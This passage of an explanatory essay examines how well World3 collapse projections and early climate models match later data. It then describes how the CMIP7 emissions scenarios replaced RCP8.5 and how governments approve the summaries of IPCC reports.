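Some of the fitted values are unrealistic. The share of potential workers in the labour force rose from 0.75 to an impossible 1.02. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, which pushes most of the damage from today's pollution into the next century. With such a long delay, pollution could hardly cause a collapse in the 2020s, so the fit gives little independent evidence that resource depletion will be the cause. The team suspected that using carbon dioxide to represent all pollution had distorted this part of the model.

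Nebel and colleagues also give the default lifetime of industrial capital as 2 years. Their search raised it to 15.24 years, the largest relative change of any parameter. But Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, part of the documentation for a software version of World3, lists the default as 14 years and cites the 1974 technical report. The 2 may come from a neighbouring parameter, the lifetime of agricultural inputs, which Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp* lists as 2 years. Other defaults in the team's table, such as the pollution delay, match Wolfram's.

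This discrepancy matters because the model divides capital by its lifetime to find how much wears out each year, as the equations published by WorldDynamics show. A lifetime of 14 years means replacing about 7% of all factories and machines a year, and a lifetime of 2 years means replacing half. Industry could hardly have grown with a lifetime of 2 years, so the standard run in the comparison probably used 14. If the 2 is a misprint, the largest change in the study shrinks from 662% to 9%. If the search really started from 2, part of it went into correcting a mistake.

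A search of this kind can also stop at a local minimum, a set of values that no single change improves although a better set exists elsewhere. The team acknowledged this and ran the search several times with different settings. The errors were similar, and every run ended in overshoot and collapse. This is some evidence that collapse doesn't depend on one particular setting, but every run used the same equations, including those economists had disputed since the 1970s.

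The team's defence of its weights is weaker, because total errors calculated with different weights are not comparable. Two other sets of weights gave a higher total, which the team took as a sign that its original set was reasonable. But one of those sets gave more weight to the series compared by growth rate, which include the model's worst fits, and that alone raises the total.

### The predicted turning points

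Turner dated the start of a steep fall in industrial output to 2015, but output was still growing a decade later. Manufacturing output per person reached a record $1,936 in constant prices, according to UN figures reported in SUFE's *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*, a 2025 item from a Shanghai university newsletter. Manufacturing grew by nearly 3% in 2024, according to EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026), and *Industry Report December 2025* (2025) shows world industrial production rising in August 2025.

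Nebel and colleagues expected the collapse between 2024 and 2030. There is no sign of a downturn in the industrial figures for the first two years of that period, though it isn't over yet. As early evidence, the team pointed to a fall in the UN's index of human development from 2019, a rise in the death rate in 2020 and a fall in the education index in 2021. Most of this coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the team conceded that World3 cannot reproduce such short shocks.

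Population is also on course to peak later than in the standard run. The United Nations (2024) expects it to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. This is also a projection, but for population to start falling in about 2030, present trends would have to change suddenly.

These misses are evidence against the dates and the standard run, but much weaker evidence against the general claim that growth must end before 2100. The collapse in World3 can come decades later if the modeller assumes more resources, so the general claim is hard to refute with data from years when growth is still under way.

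### Early climate models

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with later observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

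A climate projection can fail because the modeller misunderstood the climate or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. They multiplied this ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

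Implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared the ratio of warming to change in radiative forcing in 17 old projections with the same ratio in the real world. By this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The study did not rerun the old models with real emissions.

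The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues. Their middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Much of the excess came from overestimating methane and halocarbons, the group of chemicals that includes CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol began to restrict the next year. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than in reality. Together, the two figures imply that the model warmed by roughly a fifth too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

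The correction also showed that some projections had been right by accident. Several models from the 1970s projected too much warming per unit of forcing, probably because they ignored the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, much as the errors in births and deaths did in World3. One of these models passed the simple temperature test but failed the corrected one.

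The rise from 10 passes to 14 makes the improvement look larger than it was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, the projections averaged 0.69 by both methods. Some probably passed the corrected test because uncertainty about past forcing makes it harder to rule a model out. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three come from the 1988 study.

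Even so, these models passed a harder test than World3 has. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have missed the warming. The models predicted the reversal because they represented its cause.

### Wrong physics and wrong assumptions about society

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, defends judging errors in the physics separately from errors in the emissions forecasts, because future emissions depend on "human societal behavior, not physical systems". A physicist can be right about how carbon dioxide affects the climate without knowing how many power stations China will build. But a government planning its sea defences needs both the physics and the emissions forecast to be right, so the relevant score for that purpose is the uncorrected one, ten out of 17.

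Researchers can make this separation because a climate model takes emissions as an input. World3 calculates births, investment and pollution itself, so it also has to model how society behaves. If industrial output does not fall when the model projects, the cause may be a wrong figure for the resources in the ground or a wrong guess about how people respond to scarcity, and the data do not show which. Turner acknowledged that the comparison tested the scenarios as much as the model. AI forecasts have the same problem, because progress depends on what companies invest and what governments allow as well as on what is technically possible.

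Unlike physical laws, social habits may change after a turning point. Nebel and colleagues accept that people would reorganise their economies during a collapse, and they consider their model's links valid only while the curves are still rising.

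## How climate scenarios are built and replaced

Climate modellers have to work from scenarios because no law of physics determines how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) people will emit. Research groups around the world share one small set of scenarios so they can compare results and build on each other's work. They replace the set every six to eight years. The latest replacement, published in April 2026, lowered the top of the range sharply and raised the bottom a little.

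### One scenario from start to finish

In an interview with the climate news website Carbon Brief, the Dutch modeller Prof Detlef van Vuuren calls the process a relay, in which each group of researchers does its part and passes the result on. The highest scenario in the new set, called High, shows how this works.

The High scenario starts with a storyline, a description in words of how society develops. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a world of regional rivalry in which nationalism returns, countries raise trade barriers and focus on their own security, and climate policies collapse. Other researchers have put numbers on this storyline, including population and economic output up to 2100.

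A team then feeds the numbers into an integrated assessment model, which links population, economy, energy and land use to emissions. The modellers make assumptions about policy and the cost of each technology, and the model calculates which fuels people burn and how they use land. The result is a series of yearly emissions of CO₂, other greenhouse gases and air pollutants. The organisers asked several teams to produce their own version of each scenario, then chose one version of each. For High they chose a run of a model called GCAM, in which the world emits 55 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2100 (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). Current emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year.

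Analysts adjust the series to join up with the historical record, then pass it to the climate modellers. The most detailed models, called Earth system models, simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. They need so much computing time that each team can run only a few scenarios. In earlier rounds every team used the same CO₂ concentrations. This time the organisers want most models to start from emissions and calculate how much CO₂ stays in the air. The results will therefore reflect scientists' uncertainty about how much CO₂ forests and oceans absorb.

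Simple climate models give a faster, rougher answer. Hausfather ran the High scenario through 841 versions of a simple model called FaIR, each with slightly different assumptions about the climate. The middle result was 3.3°C of warming in 2100 compared with the late nineteenth century, and 90% of the results fell between 2.6°C and 4.4°C.

In the last step, impact researchers convert the coarse output of the climate models into local detail, correct known biases, and use the result to study harvests, floods or ice sheets.

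The relay leaves out a feedback that was central to World3, in which pollution and hunger affected population and industry. In the High scenario, the world warms by more than 3°C, but the damage has no effect on the economy. The organisers asked for the feedback to be left out because impact researchers would otherwise count the same damage twice, and because integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that their judgement of what is plausible depends on this assumption, especially for the hottest scenarios.

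### The arithmetic of emissions

However complicated the model, its emissions have to obey a simple equation called the Kaya identity, after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except CO₂. Economists call energy divided by income "energy intensity" and CO₂ divided by energy "carbon intensity".

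When the yearly changes are small, the growth rate of emissions is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the four terms. If population grows by 0.5% a year and income per head by 2%, while energy intensity falls by 1.5% and carbon intensity by 0.5%, emissions rise by about 0.5% a year (0.5 + 2 − 1.5 − 0.5). If energy intensity instead falls by 2.5% and carbon intensity by 2%, with the same growth in population and income per head, emissions fall by about 2% a year.

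Emissions that start at 40 billion tonnes a year and grow by 0.5% annually reach about 58 billion tonnes a year after 75 years, slightly more than in the High scenario. If they fall by 2% a year instead, they reach about 9 billion.

Small differences in the rates have large effects over such periods. In RCP8.5, the old top scenario, emissions triple by 2100, which requires growth of about 1.2% a year for 90 years. With population and income growing as in the example, this happens if the two intensities fall by a combined 1.3% a year instead of 2%. That gap of 0.7 percentage points is hard to detect in a few years of data, which helps explain why experts argued for so long about whether the scenario was realistic.

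The identity also shows that as long as people exist, earn money and use energy, net emissions can reach zero only if carbon intensity does. Emissions that shrink by a fixed percentage each year never reach zero. Net emissions can fall below zero only if people remove more CO₂ from the air than they emit.

Modellers can change the individual terms without changing the total. According to Hausfather, the latest update to the middle-of-the-road storyline added a billion people, bringing the population in 2100 to 9.9 billion, but left the size of the world economy largely unchanged. Income per head therefore fell by about as much as population rose. The terms also affect each other, for instance when rich countries invest in cleaner energy, so a modeller can't choose the four rates freely.

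### From the IPCC to the research community

| Year | Set | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | SA90 | IPCC | Four scenarios, from "business as usual" to strict controls |
| 1992 | IS92 | IPCC | Six scenarios without new climate policies |
| 2000 | SRES | IPCC | Forty scenarios from four storylines, without climate policies |
| 2011 | Representative concentration pathways (RCPs) | Research community | Four pathways for greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate |
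| 2017 | Shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) | Research community | Five storylines, combined with different levels of warming influence |
| 2026 | CMIP7 scenarios | Research community | Seven emissions paths |

The IPCC wrote the first three sets of climate scenarios itself. In 2006 it decided to leave the next set to researchers, and the following year more than 150 of them met in the Netherlands, with its support, to plan the work.

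Speed was one reason for the change. Under the old system, climate modellers had to wait for the emissions scenarios, and impact researchers had to wait for the modellers' results. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010) says that this slowed the exchange of information between disciplines, and that the old scenarios had not properly examined efforts to cut emissions or adapt. The change also suited the IPCC's role of assessing other people's research, since having to assess its own scenarios put it in an awkward position.

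The researchers started in the middle of the sequence by choosing four levels of forcing, or trapped heat, for the year 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. For each level they took a suitable emissions pathway from existing studies, the highest being RCP8.5. Climate modellers could start work on these four pathways at once, while other researchers wrote new storylines. Moss, Babiker and colleagues, in *Towards new scenarios for analysis of emissions*, expected this parallel process to save time by letting everyone begin within the same framework.

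Researchers did not finish the storylines until 2017. The five storylines describe sustainable development, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality, and growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas. Modellers combined a storyline with a forcing level by adjusting carbon prices or emissions limits until a simple climate model reached that level. The label SSP5-8.5, for example, means the fifth storyline with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre.

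In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, gives three reasons why sets of climate scenarios have to be replaced. First, each new set has to match what has happened since the last one was made. Second, policy changes which questions are useful. A scenario without any climate policy made sense in 1990, but many governments have had climate policies for years. Third, the models need more information than they used to. Projections in the 1980s covered little more than greenhouse gases, the solar cycle and a few volcanoes, while current models also need data on air pollution, irrigation, deforestation and many other things.

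### The redesign of 2023 to 2026

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme, organises the shared experiments. Work on the new scenarios needed for its seventh round, CMIP7, began in June 2023 with a three-day meeting in Reading, England. About 40 scientists attended in person and another 40 online, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. An open call then led to a steering committee of about 20 members.

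The committee presented its first ideas in two webinars in September 2023. Late that year it sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people from around the world, and in May 2024 it invited comments from any scientist or user. The integrated assessment teams started work in September 2024. The journal *Geoscientific Model Development* opened the paper to public comment in January 2025 and published the final version on 7 April 2026. The emissions data followed on 1 September.

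The table gives Hausfather's figures for the seven scenarios, with the middle FaIR result for warming.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Net CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | Similar to High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
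| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Same as Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Cuts that will probably keep warming below 2°C | −9 | 673 | 1.8°C |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts that seem plausible | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then carbon removal on a huge scale | −25 | 384 | 1.7°C |

In the FaIR climate model, the top scenarios of the three previous generations all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged such high emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted some climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly than the old scenario assumed. Van Vuuren says in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) that reaching this judgment took a good deal of discussion and that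 some participants had expected a higher top scenario.

No scenario now stays below 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Emissions did not start falling in 2020, as the lowest of the previous scenarios had assumed. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then falls back towards 1.5°C, which researchers call an overshoot.

High is also lower than its designers first indicated. The April paper included provisional figures and described them as roughly consistent with the final ones. In July, Pielke (2026) calculated in *The Retreat Continues* that total fossil CO₂ in High had since fallen by 21%, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes. In May, van Vuuren had said that by 2150 High would reach about the same forcing that RCP8.5 reaches some fifty years earlier. With the final figures, Hausfather finds a 60% chance of more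 than 4°C of warming by 2150 and a 20% chance of more than 5°C. That is still extremely hot, but the central estimate is probably somewhat below the 4.9°C that RCP8.5 gives for 2100.

### RCP8.5 as business as usual

When researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost 50%. Even so, they didn't present the scenario as the likely future. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no climate policy. Some of those scenarios had emissions as low as RCP4.5's.

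Many later papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the scenario's fivefold rise in coal use was exceptionally unlikely, and might need more coal than anyone could recover. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Peters told their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, went further and accused climate science of failing to correct itself.

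Defenders reply that an unlikely scenario can still be useful. Van Vuuren wants the Dutch government to consider more than the most likely rise in sea level when it decides how high to build its dikes. Schmidt adds that strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. For its last report, the IPCC averaged the models' results at particular levels of warming, and only SSP5-8.5 brought enough models to 3°C and 4°C. In a comparison of ice sheet models, none showed Greenland melting as fast as it actually has, even under RCP8.5. If those models react too weakly to warming, a scenario with too much warming may give a more realistic estimate of the melting.

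These uses justify running RCP8.5 but not calling it business as usual. A researcher can study what an ice sheet does at 4°C of warming without knowing how likely that warming is. An economist estimating the cost of doing nothing does need to know how likely it is, and will overestimate the cost by treating the worst case as the expected one.

The mislabelling also makes progress look greater than it was. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than the new Medium scenario. Hausfather, Peters and Forster compared Medium with the average of the old scenarios without climate policy, which reach about 3.5°C, and attribute only about 0.7°C of the difference to better technology and policy. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Van Vuuren is more pessimistic, because emissions have followed the middle of the 2010 range and the Paris goals are now much harder to reach.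 These assessments are compatible, since van Vuuren measures progress against the goals governments set, while Hausfather and his colleagues measure it against where the world might have been heading.

### The political reaction

On 16 May 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that the RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the committee, the IPCC, had neither written nor retired RCP8.5. The IPCC stated that it did not own the new scenarios or the old ones. Calling RCP8.5 wrong also mistakes it for a forecast. Van Vuuren compares using it to allowing for traffic jams before a drive to Paris, which isn't a mistake even if the road turns out to be clear.

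The US government had made a stronger case a year earlier. An executive order of May 2025 criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome, as Hausfather and Peters did in 2020. But the order used the scenario as an example of misleading science under the previous government, and the White House has since supported the kind of policy rollback that the High scenario assumes.

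Schmidt says it is bad faith to call the retirement a major reversal, because researchers had planned the update for years. The policy scholar Roger Pielke, a longtime critic of RCP8.5, calls the decision huge news. Schmidt is right that the replacement was routine, but the change was unusually large, because the top of the range had barely moved over the previous three generations of scenarios.

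### Whether to attach probabilities

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, and they don't estimate likelihood more precisely than that. They expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because they designed both to be as extreme as is still plausible. They also warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely future. They think existing methods for calculating probabilities depend on subjective choices that most of their colleagues don't share. Probabilities are also hard to estimate because emissions depend on human decisions, including those of the governments that read the scenarios.

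Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Harvey that this reluctance leaves users to judge the likelihoods themselves and that it made RCP8.5 easy to misunderstand. She would like experts to say more about how likely the scenarios are, especially the extremes.

Climate scientists can estimate the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under each emissions scenario, but a planner also needs a probability for each scenario to calculate the overall chance. In Hausfather's figures, the chance is about 25% if emissions follow Medium and continue after 2100, and 60% if they follow High. If these are the only two possibilities and High has a probability of 10%, the overall chance is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 29%. It rises to 39% if High has a probability of 40%.

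Anyone who plans around a single scenario in effect treats it as certain. Schmidt says that banks and consultants have used the previous set of scenarios as if it were a prediction, and that people planning for climate change have often assumed one pathway was the most likely. So people assume probabilities even when none are published. Publishing several competing expert estimates, with the reasons they differ, would give these users a better basis for planning than their own guesses without suggesting that the experts agree.

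### Reliance on carbon removal

Every scenario in which temperatures peak and then fall relies on taking CO₂ out of the air. People can do this by planting forests, burning crops for energy and burying the CO₂, or filtering the air with machines. Hausfather counts 655 billion tonnes of removals by 2150 in the Very Low scenario, 1,360 billion in Low and 2,360 billion in Low-to-Negative. The last figure equals about sixty years of current emissions.

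Critics worry that such figures give politicians an excuse to delay. Van Vuuren responds that the world can emit perhaps another 100 billion tonnes if it is to stay within 1.5°C, and that even a path he calls very optimistic would exceed this by 500 billion. On that path, emissions hold steady at 40 billion tonnes a year for five years, which adds 200 billion. They then fall in a straight line to zero over twenty years, averaging 20 billion a year, which adds another 400 billion and brings the total to 600 billion. Removing the excess in the second half of the century would take about 10 billion tonnes a year.

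He blames the need for removal on government inaction rather than on the models. According to the IPCC's last report, limiting warming to 1.5°C required a 43% cut in emissions by 2030 even with removals, and the world is nowhere near that. But after publishing early scenarios with large removals, he came to doubt that anyone could achieve them, and in 2018 he published alternatives that relied more on renewable energy and changes in diet.

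By his calculation, returning to 1.5°C now requires removing carbon dioxide on a very large scale, but this doesn't establish that such removal is possible. Many of the methods are at an early stage and would cost trillions of dollars. The Low-to-Negative scenario involves storing about 1,750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide underground by 2150. That exceeds the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes estimated in a 2025 study, but falls within the study's range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion.

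Temperatures in 2100 don't show this risk. The Very Low and Low-to-Negative scenarios end the century within 0.1°C of each other, but Low-to-Negative needs more than three times as much CO₂ removal by 2150. If the removal technology fails, a world that followed Low-to-Negative will have emitted far more CO₂ than one that followed Very Low, and will have no way to bring the temperature back down.

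### Who writes the scenarios

Moving the work out of the IPCC raised a problem of legitimacy. The IPCC answers to its member governments, but the scenario writers are a loose network of researchers. Pielke estimates in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that the integrated assessment community consists of about two hundred people at some fifteen institutions. Of the 29 people credited with the dataset that accompanied the April paper, 16 work at two institutes, one near Vienna and one in Potsdam. The 36 institutions behind the paper and the data include 15 in Europe, 2 in India, 2 in Africa and 1 in China.

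Pielke could find no public charter, selection rules or declarations of interest for the scenario committee. By comparison, committees that advise US federal agencies must file a public charter, and experts at the European Food Safety Authority must declare their interests every year. The organisers held an open review in 2024 and the journal held another in 2025, so Pielke goes too far in saying that the public had no chance to comment, though being able to comment doesn't settle who makes the decisions.

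He also cites an analysis by Tejal Kanitkar and two colleagues in India of 556 scenarios from the last IPCC report. In every scenario, average income in regions with 60% of the world's people was still below the global average in 2050. The Bariloche group had made much the same complaint about World3, that its modellers assumed present inequality would continue.

Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but leave questions of fairness to other studies. They argue that a tonne of CO₂ warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so the distribution of emissions hardly affects a climate model. That is a good defence for a climate experiment, but a weaker one when people also use the economic side of the scenarios. Pielke notes that some of the same modellers produce scenarios that central banks use to test whether commercial banks could withstand climate change, and those users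 need to know which countries grow and which bear the costs.

### Results that arrive out of date

Delays continued under the parallel process. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that, in the previous round, the first emissions runs began in 2015 and the last climate runs finished in 2020. By the time climate results were available, several of the projected years had already passed. Impact researchers could start only once they had those results, so the IPCC's latest report on impacts made limited use of the new scenarios.

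For the new set, the organisers used actual emissions up to 2023, asked modellers to stay close to current trends until 2025, and let the scenarios diverge from 2026. The emissions data therefore include the pandemic and its aftermath. Hausfather reports that in September 2026 modelling groups were just starting the full climate simulations and expected initial results later that year. The next IPCC reports are due from about 2028. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that this schedule leaves impact researchers little time.

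Even a new set of scenarios can become outdated. The cost of renewable energy fell faster than many modellers had expected. Van Vuuren's team is now adding data centres to its model as a separate source of electricity demand, and expects them to raise emissions by a few percent.

Schmidt thinks a decade between updates is far too long and that yearly updates are possible if funders pay for them. Emulators, which are fast programs trained to imitate the full climate models, could help. They still do poorly on daily weather and on temperatures that rise and then fall, because the full models have produced few examples of such reversals to train them on. For emissions scenarios, an institute near Vienna now runs a database that collects new studies as they appear and releases them once or twice a year.

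## How governments approve the findings of climate scientists

Researchers write climate scenarios independently of governments, but governments must agree on every line of the IPCC's summaries of climate research. The panel has 195 member countries, whose delegates meet about twice a year to decide what to assess and how to pay for it. For each assessment, they elect a Bureau of climate experts from all regions to lead the work. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and ways to adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines the three groups' findings. A full cycle takes five to seven years.

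### From outline to approved summary

A report begins with scoping, in which invited experts draft an outline and governments approve or change it. For the seventh assessment, now under way, governments agreed on the outlines in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors, and the IPCC's Bureau chose from the nominees. In Working Group III, 52% of the chosen authors come from developing countries and 59% are new to the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

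The report then goes through three rounds of review: experts review the first draft, experts and governments the second, and governments alone the third (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026*, 2026). Any expert may register for the first round, which for Working Group I ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do.

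The IPCC's own counts for the sixth assessment show how much work this involves.

| Report | Authors | Publications cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I (2021) | 234 | Over 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Working Group II (2022) | 270 | Over 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Working Group III (2022) | 278 | Over 18,000 | 59,212 |

The comments total almost 200,000, more than twice as many as in the fourth assessment. The literature has also grown quickly. The fifth assessment, completed in 2014, summarised just over 30,000 papers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2014).

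Finally, delegates and authors meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the new wording still matches the chapters it summarizes. A sentence passes once nobody in the room objects. Governments accept the full report, which runs to thousands of pages, without editing it this way.

Governments can remove a true statement from the summary much more easily than they can insert a false one, because authors can refuse a sentence that the chapters don't support but can't force governments to keep a supported one.

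### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary with two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence describes how well established a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high, then combine these ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Likelihood is a probability, which authors give only when they can estimate it, and normally only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence.

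| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scales measure different things. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The vocabulary makes it possible to follow a finding from one report to the next. In 1995 the IPCC wrote of a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it called human influence extremely likely to be the main cause. In 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. (Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, date that last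 step to 2007, but the 2007 report used the word for the warming itself, not for its cause.)

Readers can still misunderstand the terms. The sixth assessment gives 2.5°C to 4°C as the likely warming from a doubling of CO₂. "Likely" leaves up to a one in three chance that the true figure is outside that range, so 4°C is not a worst case. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers typically took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem.

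### The 2010 review

The present vocabulary dates from 2010, when the panel was under attack for an error. In its 2007 report, Working Group II had called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high". The date had no basis in research and came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article.

In March 2010 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that reviewers' doubts about the glacier passage had not been properly addressed. It also found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little supporting evidence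 or were too vague to be proved wrong.

Over the next two years the panel adopted common guidance on uncertainty, a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, tighter rules on unpublished sources and an executive committee to act between sessions. It did not adopt every recommendation. For example, the reviewers wanted the executive committee to include people from outside the IPCC, but governments limited membership to insiders.

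These reforms dealt mostly with scientific mistakes and management. The reviewers also asked governments to send written comments before meeting to approve summaries, but left the consensus requirement in place.

### What approval gains and what it costs

Approval makes it harder for governments to dispute the science later. Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist at Princeton and longtime IPCC author, told Harvey and Schonhardt that the panel had won the trust of all governments, which allowed them to negotiate climate treaties based on its findings. Pamela McElwee, a scientist at Rutgers University, said the negotiation also helps make the summaries understandable to policymakers.

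Governments can approve a summary and then refuse to endorse the report it summarizes. In October 2018 they approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to note it. The four governments did not claim that the summary misrepresented the science, which would have been awkward after approving it, but they prevented the conference from formally endorsing the report.

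The best-known case of governments removing material from a summary occurred in Berlin in April 2014, when they met to approve the Working Group III summary. The draft included graphs of emissions by country income group, which showed rapid growth in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries feared they would be given new obligations if income groups replaced the existing division between developed and developing countries. Delegates could not agree, so they cut the graphs and the related text. The material remained in the technical summary and the full report, where few politicians would look for it.

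The authors disagreed about what this meant. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter about cuts to that part of the summary and suggested renaming the summary the "Summary by Policymakers". In *Science* that July, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha pointed out that sorting countries by income is itself a choice with political consequences. They had a point, since the same data can make China look like a large polluter or a country with modest historical emissions per person. But the summary could have shown several groupings side by side instead of leaving them all out.

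Cuts on this scale are unusual. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final texts and found that summaries generally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree. In the case the researchers followed most closely, the summary's authors made most of the changes before the approval meeting, in response to governments' written comments.

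The evidence that climate scientists are cautious is stronger than the evidence that governments make them cautious. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed past assessments and concluded that scientists had tended to underestimate changes such as sea level rise. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because its scientists had no model of it that they trusted. Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues (2012) found that the sea had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, against a central IPCC projection of 2. The caution isn't uniform, however, since the glacier error exaggerated the danger and the 2012 study found that the temperature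 projections were about right.

### The timetable for the seventh assessment

Governments normally agree on an assessment's timetable easily. They have failed to agree on one for the seventh assessment at six in-person sessions in a row: Istanbul in January 2024, Sofia later that year, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. They have agreed only that the synthesis report should appear in 2029.

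The dispute is about the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028 and is meant to inform the national pledges that follow. In Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the remaining four.

| Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Reports ready for the 2028 summit |
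|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |

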